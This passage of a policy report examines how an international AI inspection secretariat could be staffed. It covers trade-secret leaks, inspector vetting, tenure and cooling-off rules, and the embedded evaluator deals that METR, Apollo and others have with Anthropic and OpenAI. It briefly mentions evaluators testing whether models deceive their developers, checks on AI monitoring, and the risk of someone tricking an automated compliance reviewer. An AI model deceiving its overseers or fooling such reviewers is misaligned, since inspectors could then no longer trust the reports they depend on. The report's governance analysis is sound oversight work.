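| Training methods and architecture | Largely | Months to perhaps two years | Rival firms, foreign governments |
| Compute plans | Yes | Until announced or visible | Rivals, investors, suppliers |
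| Unreleased capabilities | Yes | Until release | Investors, rivals, governments |
| Security weaknesses | Often | Until the firm fixes them | Criminals, intelligence services |

The lifetimes in the table are estimates. Evaluators who test whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons may see answers that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. These answers are more like a method of making nerve agent than a business plan, and they do not lose their sensitivity over time as the secrets in the table do.

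A chemical process secret can last for decades but is useful to only a few competitors. A training method might help every AI firm but may be out of date before an inspector's first contract ends. The OPCW's five-year secrecy agreement would outlast most AI firms' commercial secrets. But for the first year or two, a leaked AI secret would be easier to use than a chemical one. An AI firm can try a new training method within weeks if it has the chips, while a chemical company that learns of a rival's catalyst may have to rebuild a plant to benefit.

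### Two engineers in court

Trade-secret cases give some evidence of what thieves take. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors showed that in 2022 and 2023 he copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train its models. He pasted text from the files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another.

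The jury found that Ding took protected secrets about how to make thousands of chips work together, which an inspector checking a firm's compute might well see. He did not take a model's weights. The verdict does not include a monetary value for the secrets, though the number of counts suggests that prosecutors had many secrets to choose from.

The other well-known case has not reached a verdict on the facts. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had sold about $7 million of company shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal device before resigning. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material. xAI then sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. In February 2026 the court dismissed that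 complaint, with permission to amend it, because its allegations were mostly about the former employees' conduct rather than OpenAI's.

The firm that lost the secret could therefore act against the person within days but had trouble reaching the new employer. A chemical company whose rival hires a former OPCW inspector has the same prospects. But xAI had computer records of copying, and neither case rested on what someone remembered. A court would find a claim based on memory much harder to judge.

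California law makes prevention harder too. It voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so an engineer can move straight from one San Francisco firm to another. Britain allows such agreements if they last no longer than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, was holding some British staff to non-compete terms of up to a year while still paying them. The company presumably expects what they know to be worth much less by the time those terms end.

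### Who could do the inspecting

Most people who understand how firms train frontier models work for those firms or used to. The firms are in a few cities, mainly San Francisco and London, and they pay very well. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical salaries of £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is roughly an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award, which employees receive in addition to salary.

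Staff at AI firms also change jobs often. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, these figures would mean annual departures of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI (1 − √0.80 and 1 − √0.67). The OPCW's seven-year limit forces out about 14% a year. AI firms therefore have similar turnover without a tenure limit, and their departing staff usually join competitors instead of returning home.

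There are few specialist evaluators. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, listed about two dozen technical staff on its website in late 2026, and its founder came from OpenAI. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. If all six are on that list, about a quarter of METR's technical staff are assessing one company. They cannot share what they see with colleagues who might be assessing a rival, so each new client occupies staff whom METR cannot easily reassign.

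More money would help, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But even with funding, it takes time to teach people to recognize a suspicious training run, and those who learn this at METR become more attractive recruits for AI firms.

### Officials who test models

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its staff are mostly civil servants. According to its job advertisements, it requires a criminal record check and the government's basic security screening. It strongly prefers people who can pass the counter-terrorist check, and some posts need a higher clearance. The OPCW's advertisement for inspectors mentions less vetting. Civil service rules can also delay or restrict the jobs officials take for up to two years after they leave, and are strictest for senior staff.

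British criminal law protects companies' commercial secrets unevenly. The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers matters such as defence, intelligence and international relations, so it might cover a model's ability to attack computer networks but would not cover a pricing plan. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to pass trade secrets to a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. But an official who took a training method to another British firm would face the civil courts. The firms give the institute access voluntarily, and the detailed terms are largely unpublished.

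The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. A serving federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and dismissal. That law is worded to cover serving officials, so a former official's leak would probably fall under ordinary trade-secrets law. Another criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so most officials who own shares in a firm cannot test it. Former officials can join a firm they tested, but can never represent it to the government on a specific matter they worked on. CAISI's agreements with firms are also unpublished.

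The European Union has the most complete written rules. Its AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office power to examine the most capable general-purpose models, including their source code. Article 78 obliges everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets. Authorities can ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also bind Commission officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave. An official who wants a new job within two years of leaving must tell the Commission, which can forbid the job if it relates to the official's last three years of work and conflicts with the Commission's interests.

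The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and can warn it of dangerous models. They must be independent of AI providers, take no instructions and publish a declaration of their interests. OPCW inspectors work under similar rules, but panel members normally keep another job. A professor on the panel may have students who plan to work at DeepMind, and the declaration might not show this.

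American states leave more to the firms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use outside assessors but lets them withhold trade secrets. It does not require them to hire an auditor, and it sets no staffing rules for auditors. Illinois's 2026 law also provides for outside auditors. An auditor whom a firm chooses and pays will presumably learn its secrets under a commercial contract, which can be strict about confidentiality while leaving independence to the auditor's own professional standards.

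### METR moves into Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic would pay Accenture despite saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

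The METR arrangement, which began in October, is a stronger test of the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the firm. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing the removed text.

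In return, the six accepted binding confidentiality agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their material. This applies the need-to-know rule inside the evaluator as well as inside the firm. The rule protects against careless remarks to colleagues, but it does much less if one of the six resigns and joins a competitor. Neither Anthropic nor the press has reported any restriction on where they can work next.

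METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to information that only a small group inside the organisation can see, and claims that limiting who knows what also reduces insider risk. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier firms. It does accept large amounts of free use of the firms' models, which would be expensive to test at full price. A firm could therefore punish METR by withdrawing free use, even though it gives METR no money.

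An outside auditor has also examined the platform on which METR runs evaluations, for METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*. A Type 1 report assesses whether an organisation's controls are suitably designed at a given date, whereas a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents show that an evaluator holding several firms' secrets can become a target, as the OPCW did for Russian military intelligence.

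Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for outside evaluators, with METR on the top tier and other evaluators getting less access. Evaluators on the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can challenge.

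Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way American regulators station examiners inside large banks, but accepts that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that METR is there by invitation, while a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit. Regulators can also order a bank to change its practices.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has moved more cautiously. In its summer exercise, the two researchers from METR and Redwood were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could cut sensitive passages from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the cuts. These controls would have stopped Ding's method of theft almost completely, but they did not restrict what the researchers remembered.

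In September, OpenAI set out seven principles it wanted safety assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The firms feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to rivals.

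On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors. Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will work inside OpenAI for four months. Staff from Transluce, another non-profit research group, will spend six weeks there checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception. METR intends to examine OpenAI's largest training run of one type and to test its monitoring again. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

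Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. The power to approve assessors is much like a government's right to refuse an inspector. A company can use it honestly, to keep out someone who has just accepted a job with a competitor, or dishonestly, to keep out a specialist who would ask awkward questions. OpenAI has not been accused of using it dishonestly. Iran's treatment of the enrichment inspectors suggests why assessors should be able to say publicly when OpenAI has rejected someone.

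Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. According to Apollo's account, which he quotes, OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the deal.

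Some of the assessors have commercial interests that a treaty inspectorate would not tolerate. Apollo sells a monitoring product, and Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might later be sold has a reason to keep a possible buyer happy, even if it intends to stay independent.

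The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* address assessors' later employment with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Neither the OPCW's confidentiality annex nor the reported terms at Anthropic contain these measures. A one-year cooling-off period would cover much of the useful life of most secrets an assessor could remember.

| Evaluator | Confidentiality | Conflicts of interest | Vetting | Later jobs |
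|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Civil service duties; terms with firms largely unpublished | Civil service rules | Criminal record check and basic screening; higher clearance for some posts | Possible restrictions for up to two years |
| US CAISI | Criminal penalties for serving officials; terms with firms unpublished | Officials cannot work on matters affecting their own finances | Federal background check | Can join a tested firm, with limits on representing it |
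| EU AI Office | Article 78; secrecy duty continues after leaving | Panel experts publish their interests | No special clearance in the AI Act | Commission can forbid a conflicting job for two years |
| METR at Anthropic | Binding agreements; closed team | No shares in Anthropic; no AI company funding | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI's assessors | Controlled on-site work; OpenAI can ask for cuts | Disclosure | OpenAI approves team members in many cases | Cooling-off periods |

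In the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies promised, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI now present their evaluators as part of keeping that promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the assessments "support our commitments" under the accord. No separate auditor with powers over all the signatories appears to have started work, and each firm still negotiates its own terms with its inspectors.

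## Staffing rules for an international AI secretariat

An international secretariat would replace these separate deals with one set of rules for everyone who inspects an AI firm. None exists yet, but plans go back at least to 2023, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for an AI body similar to the IAEA. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. More than 30 political leaders have since endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

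### What the proposals offer on staff

These plans discuss inspectors largely in general terms. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, wants "a highly international staff" because the agency would need both expertise and the appearance of neutrality. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for inspectors with specialised knowledge of AI but would restrict what they see. They would have enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but "not enough access to see exactly what kind of tasks are being performed". Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. They blame the OPCW's seven-year limit on service for a brain drain and want the AI body to learn from it, but leave "how to staff it professionally" to later work.

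Some researchers would rather reduce what inspectors learn. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI system could read a firm's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what bears on compliance, for example that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to make sure that the review ran every time and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, similarly describes an ideal scheme in which each side learns that the other is keeping the rules and both keep their most important secrets. Its main report on the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), covers five families of possible agreements. If such tools work well, inspectors will know fewer secrets and staff rules will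 matter less, though someone will still have to investigate the possible violations that the tools flag.

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on AI far more capable than people, is more specific about who inspects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban the largest training runs. Smaller runs above 10²² calculations would need "explicit approval from inspectors representing the U.S. and the PRC", who would be on site and could each refuse. The two governments would also supply auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. For a challenge inspection, both the inspected state and the state that requested it would have to approve the team.

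The MIRI draft requires the technical body's staff to work under supervision, with a log of the data they open, and forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data away from a training site. But the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The US and Chinese governments could therefore receive whatever a firm in Paris or Seoul declares to the technical body, although a separate article keeps the models themselves from other governments unless the owner agrees. The head of the technical body would serve four years, renewable once, and could be recalled jointly by the US and China, as Bustani was by the OPCW's members. The articles on the technical body, training runs and inspections contain no rules on vetting, how long inspectors serve, where they can work afterwards, or compensation for a firm whose secret leaks.

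These inspectors would be government representatives, the opposite of what Article 100 of the UN Charter requires of international staff. Scher and colleagues propose this because they expect that neither government would trust a verdict it had not reached itself, and the history of arms control gives them some support. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification arrangements from 1959 to 2015 and found that when only two states had made the agreement, they inspected each other in 95% of cases. International bodies ran just 21% of all the arrangements but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. That sample is small, but it suggests that states turn to neutral inspectors when there has been an accusation. Chennery and colleagues advise governments to begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and prepare an international inspectorate for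 later.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes instead of a single secretariat. The network would have the power to pause AI development, and its inspectors would presumably be national officials under national rules.

Governments have produced less. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, criticised the White House accord of September 2026 for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and naming no public authority to receive reports. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, add that the accord does not require firms to report to regulators. Because it provides for no public inspectors, it needs no staffing rules for them.

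### Three ways to staff it

The comparison and the rules from here on are suggestions based on the record of the older inspectorates. No government or institution has proposed them.

A secretariat could copy the OPCW and hire inspectors for no more than seven years. It could hire them for a career and move them from firm to firm. Or it could borrow experts for a few months or years from governments that have already cleared them, or from AI firms.

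| | Corps with a service limit | Career corps | Lent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | More recruits to check; access ends at seven years | Fewer recruits, but a spy could stay for decades | Highest risk, since the expert's employer may be the one that wants the secret |
| Private gain | Everyone needs a new job by a fixed date | Few have to leave, though firms can outbid | Experts lent by a firm go back to a competitor |
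| Carelessness | More newcomers | Time to form good habits | Habits of another employer |
| Bias | Hope of a job in industry | Attachment to firms, which rotation reduces | Strong but easy to see |
| Recruitment | Hard | Hard for engineers, easier for investigators | Easiest |
| Acceptable to the United States? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Most likely, for its own experts |
| Acceptable to China? | Perhaps, with enough Chinese staff | Unlikely if the first recruits are mostly Western | Likely, if lending is reciprocal |
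| Acceptable to states without frontier firms? | Most likely | Less likely, since posts rarely fall vacant | Least likely, since they have few experts to lend |

Lent experts seem easier to recruit and more acceptable to the two leading powers, which is probably why the MIRI draft relies on them. But they are the worst choice for the firms being inspected. UNSCOM's borrowed technicians served the government that lent them, and an engineer lent by one AI company to inspect another would return to her old job knowing a rival's training methods. A secretariat could accept a lent expert for an emergency that nobody on its staff understands, but never one lent by a firm.

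Pay is a problem for both kinds of hired corps. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers' pay at frontier firms at $500,000 to $3 million. An engineer who took the best inspector's salary would give up at least 74% of her income. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers. A secretariat of 140 posts with a seven-year limit would need about 20 recruits a year, or 0.4% of that pool, so there are enough experts if some will accept the pay cut.

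Higher pay would be affordable. If all 140 staff earned $500,000, the bill would be $70 million a year. Lee and Hedlin put the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million, and Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend at least $400 million a year on embedded evaluation. But governments would have to pay an inspector several times what they pay their own ministers. A compromise would be to pay the engineers who read training code much more than the other staff and accept the resentment.

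China also worries that a career corps hired in 2027, mostly from American and British firms, might still be mostly Western in 2050. Many of China's best technical experts work in private research institutes, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, and the secretariat would have to recruit from these. States without frontier firms care more about getting posts at all, as the OPCW's dispute over rehiring shows. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that such a body's council combine worldwide representation with permanent seats or extra power for the leading AI nations. A country that accepts less power on the council will want its share of staff posts even more.

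None of the three models is good enough alone. Hiring investigators, team leaders and security staff as career employees, and engineers on fixed terms, would avoid the worst problems of each.

### How long the promise should last

For ordinary commercial secrets, it would be enough to require staff to stay silent for three years after leaving. At the pace of progress that Epoch AI estimated, a secret method still gives its owner a lead after one year only if it cut the computing needed by a factor of about 3. After three years the factor is 23, and hardly any single method saves that much. For information that could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, the promise of secrecy should have no end date, but the secretariat should be able to release people from it, as the draft biological protocol would have allowed.

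Engineers will object that they cannot separate the secrets they have learned from their skills. An inspector who has seen an approach fail at three firms will avoid it for the rest of her life, and no court could say whether she is breaking a promise or using her judgement. Firms might also threaten former inspectors with lawsuits to keep them from working for competitors. The secretariat could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with each departing inspector which subjects the promise covers. This would take only a few hours of a lawyer's time per person, but the written list would itself be sensitive.

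### Who should do the vetting

The secretariat should vet its own recruits and ask governments only for specified facts, as the OPCW could. It would also ask candidates about shares in AI companies, debts and family ties to firms, and repeat the questions every two years. With 140 staff and 20 recruits a year, it would carry out about 90 checks annually. That would take six investigators if each handled 15 checks a year, which is a guess.

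American plans for the firms could undercut this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the US government help AI companies obtain facility clearances, which allow a company to handle classified information. People usually need a clearance to see classified work, and foreigners seldom get one. If a firm's main training work required a clearance, the United States would in effect choose the inspectors, and the Duberg problem would return. The treaty would have to forbid states from requiring inspectors to hold a national clearance, and instead let firms keep their classified contracts in separate rooms.

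American counter-intelligence officers would say, with some justification, that an office in Geneva or The Hague cannot spot an agent whose own government has invented his past, and they could probably do it better themselves. The secretariat has to protect itself against such an agent mostly by limiting what any one person can see.

### Refusals and mixed teams

The MIRI draft gives both the inspected and the accusing state a veto over challenge inspectors, which could leave no team if the two governments distrust each other. A limited right of refusal would be safer, but three unexplained refusals a year is too many for a small inspectorate, though it might be reasonable for a large one. If only a dozen inspectors can judge a certain kind of training run, a state could remove all of them within four years. The limit should apply to the number of refusals in force at one time. A state could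 bar three inspectors without explanation, but to bar a fourth it would have to readmit one of the others or persuade a confidential panel.

Firms should have a narrower right than states to object to inspectors. An AI company could object to an inspector who had accepted a job with a competitor or owned a competitor's shares, but not on the grounds that the inspector knew too much. The panel would rule on each objection.

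This rule has a weakness: a government's evidence against a suspected spy often comes from its own spies, and it would rather break the treaty than show a panel how it got that evidence. Governments therefore need the option to exchange an existing refusal for a new one, so that they can immediately keep out someone they fear without explaining why. The panel would need perhaps five members whom all sides trust with secrets, and its deliberations would sometimes delay the start of inspections.

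No nationality should have a majority on a team, and at least one member should come from a state without a frontier AI firm. This protects against bias but does little against espionage. The rule should apply only to the makeup of teams, and recruitment should be based on merit, because balancing posts by country is slow. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites reports that pressure to balance member states, together with slow procedures, kept the EU's AI Office from filling jobs, including leadership posts.

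American export law would also have to change. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a firm that does this may need a licence. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports. Without an exemption, which Congress might refuse to grant, a multinational team might need an American licence before it could look at an American firm's code.

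### Different terms for different posts

The secretariat should set tenure by type of post.

| Post | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who review training code | Three years, renewable once | Their knowledge of current methods ages quickly, and most will want to return to research |
| Team leaders and investigators | Career, with a change of firm every two years | Judgement improves with practice, and rotation limits attachment |
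| Archive and security staff | Career, with repeated checks | Fewer people ever see the whole archive |
| Director-General and deputies | One term of six years | Nobody can offer or withhold a second |

If the secretariat has 70 engineers who stay five years on average and 70 career staff who stay fifteen, about 19 people will leave each year (14 + 5), almost the same as the 20 who would leave under a seven-year limit. But the limit would remove more team leaders. Suppose there are 20 of them and people need four years to become one. Under the limit, each leads for three years, so six or seven leave every year, compared with one or two if leaders hold career posts.

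States without frontier firms have the best case against this arrangement. The first people to fill the career posts would come mainly from countries that already have the expertise, and they would still hold those posts a generation later. The secretariat could fill only half the career posts in its first year and the rest over a decade, while it trains people from elsewhere, but it would then be short of experienced staff for years. Career employment would also require the secretariat to pay pensions, and it would leave a few long-serving officials knowing the secrets of every firm.

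### A paid year before joining an AI firm

Anyone who has seen a firm's confidential material should wait a year, on full pay, before working for an AI company. By then most of what they remember will have lost its commercial value. A paid year for 14 engineers costs $1.8 million annually at a salary of $130,000 each, or $7 million at $500,000. The International Science and Technology Center, which Scher and colleagues mention, is a precedent for paying people with dangerous knowledge to stay away from employers who might misuse it. From 1994 it helped keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work.

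The rule would hurt recruitment more than the budget. A year away from research is a long time in such a fast-moving field, and a good engineer can avoid the delay by never joining. Californian courts would probably not enforce an inspector's own promise to wait, so the treaty would also have to require governments to bar AI companies from hiring former inspectors during that year.

### When a firm's secret leaks

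When its staff leak a firm's secret, the OPCW pays the firm nothing. An AI secretariat should let the firm bring a claim itself before an independent panel, and should be required to give the panel its record of who opened which file. A fund would pay proven losses up to a cap. If each of 140 officials has a 0.1% chance a year of leaking a secret (an invented figure), the secretariat should expect about one leak every seven years. With a cap of $50 million per leak, the fund would pay at most $7 million a year on average. Inspected firms and member governments could share the cost. Member states should also be required to prosecute leaks, as the Euratom Treaty requires of its members.

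A company that loses its lead will be tempted to blame an inspector. Rival laboratories often reach the same idea independently, and a panel would struggle to tell a coincidence from a leak. Access records help by showing who saw the method, and a claim should fail if none of those officials had contact with the rival. But the records cover only what people opened, and a careful official could leak something she had good reason to read. Some victims would therefore lose their claims, and compensation capped at $50 million would not cover the loss of a very important method.

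### A researcher sent to inspect her old rival

Suppose a researcher leaves Google DeepMind for the secretariat and is first assigned to inspect OpenAI. A strict rule on past employers would bar her from inspecting DeepMind, because she might still be loyal to it, and all other leading firms, because they compete with it. The same rule would exclude most people qualified for the job.

The better choice is to bar her from inspecting DeepMind for two years and let her inspect OpenAI only if she has sold her DeepMind-related shares and given up any right to return. If she cannot sell the shares, she should do other work, since bad news about OpenAI could raise their value. To guard against bias, a colleague who has never worked for a frontier firm should write up the findings with her. The paid year would keep her from returning quickly to DeepMind.

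She could also leak DeepMind's secrets to OpenAI. If she asks OpenAI's engineers whether they have tried a certain technique, they learn that DeepMind has. The team should agree on its technical questions beforehand, and someone else should remove any that would reveal her old employer's secrets. This will make her a slightly less effective inspector, but it is still worth having someone on the team who knows where to look.

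### A Chinese inspector in San Francisco

Suppose the secretariat assigns a Chinese inspector to a firm in San Francisco. Even if she is entirely loyal to the secretariat, her government could threaten her relatives, and her teammates would notice nothing if she memorised a training method. The United States could use one of its three refusals on her, but it could not refuse every Chinese inspector, and would probably consider this the scheme's worst feature.

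A Soviet-American treaty suggests how much inspection the United States and China might accept from each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched the trucks that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, without either group going inside. American and Chinese inspectors could check chip counts, power use and seals at each other's AI firms, while colleagues from third countries examined the code. A Chinese inspector would see the compliance findings and could require a colleague to look again at anything that concerned her.

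Beijing might answer that most third-country experts come from American allies and have worked for American firms. If so, it will insist that a Chinese national see the code, and the firm will have to rely on the screening software and on making her work on the firm's machines. These measures stop her from copying files, but she can still remember what she reads.

The reverse case, an American inspecting a laboratory in Hangzhou, raises the same questions but different fears. If American firms are ahead, she has less to gain from a Chinese firm's methods. China would worry more about what she might tell American intelligence services, and could cite UNSCOM as a precedent. Reciprocity should restrain both governments, because one that shuts out the other's inspectors will lose access to the other's laboratories. Even so, neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept this arrangement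 now. They may be more willing to sign something like the MIRI draft, which gives each of them its own inspectors.

### A job offer from the firm under inspection

An inspector earning $130,000 spends three months at an AI firm, and in the last week a manager offers her $700,000 to join. The rules should require both of them to report the offer within two days. The secretariat would take her off that firm's inspection, close her access to its files, and have a colleague review what she had written since she and the manager first discussed the job. If she accepts, she waits out her paid cooling-off year and earns $570,000 less than if she had started at once.

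The firm could make up the difference with a signing bonus, but she would still face the delay. She could also say nothing about the talks, finish her report and accept the job a month later. The secretariat could not prove when the talks began, but it would know which firm she joined and should then have her last reports on that firm reviewed.

A company can influence inspectors without offering them jobs, which is a harder problem than explicit offers. If it regularly hires inspectors who treated it leniently, others will infer that leniency could get them hired too. The secretariat should publish how many former inspectors each firm employs, which costs almost nothing and lets other states see any pattern. Well-qualified people may resent a published list that makes their next job look like a bribe. Better pay would help, though it could never match what the firms offer.

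### The year the team leaders leave

If 20 team leaders each had a 15% chance of leaving in any year, and decided independently, the chance that more than half would leave in the same year would be about 1 in 26,000. When more than half do leave in one year, as happened at the OPCW in 2023, they leave for a common reason. At the OPCW it was probably a shared starting date. At an AI secretariat it could be a firm hiring a whole group at once or, if the leaders are on loan, a government recalling them.

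Career posts and staggered recruitment remove the first cause. The ban on hiring within a year weakens the second, because a firm cannot use people immediately, though it can still wait. The only defence against a recall is to employ the leaders directly.

During the paid year, people who have left the secretariat are still on its payroll and cannot yet work in the industry, so their contracts could also require them to spend part of that year training their successors. They would teach from closed cases, because opening a new file would restart the year. Some would do it grudgingly, and those with industry jobs waiting may be impatient teachers. But the secretariat would have access to its former leaders for twelve months, which the OPCW did not have in 2023.
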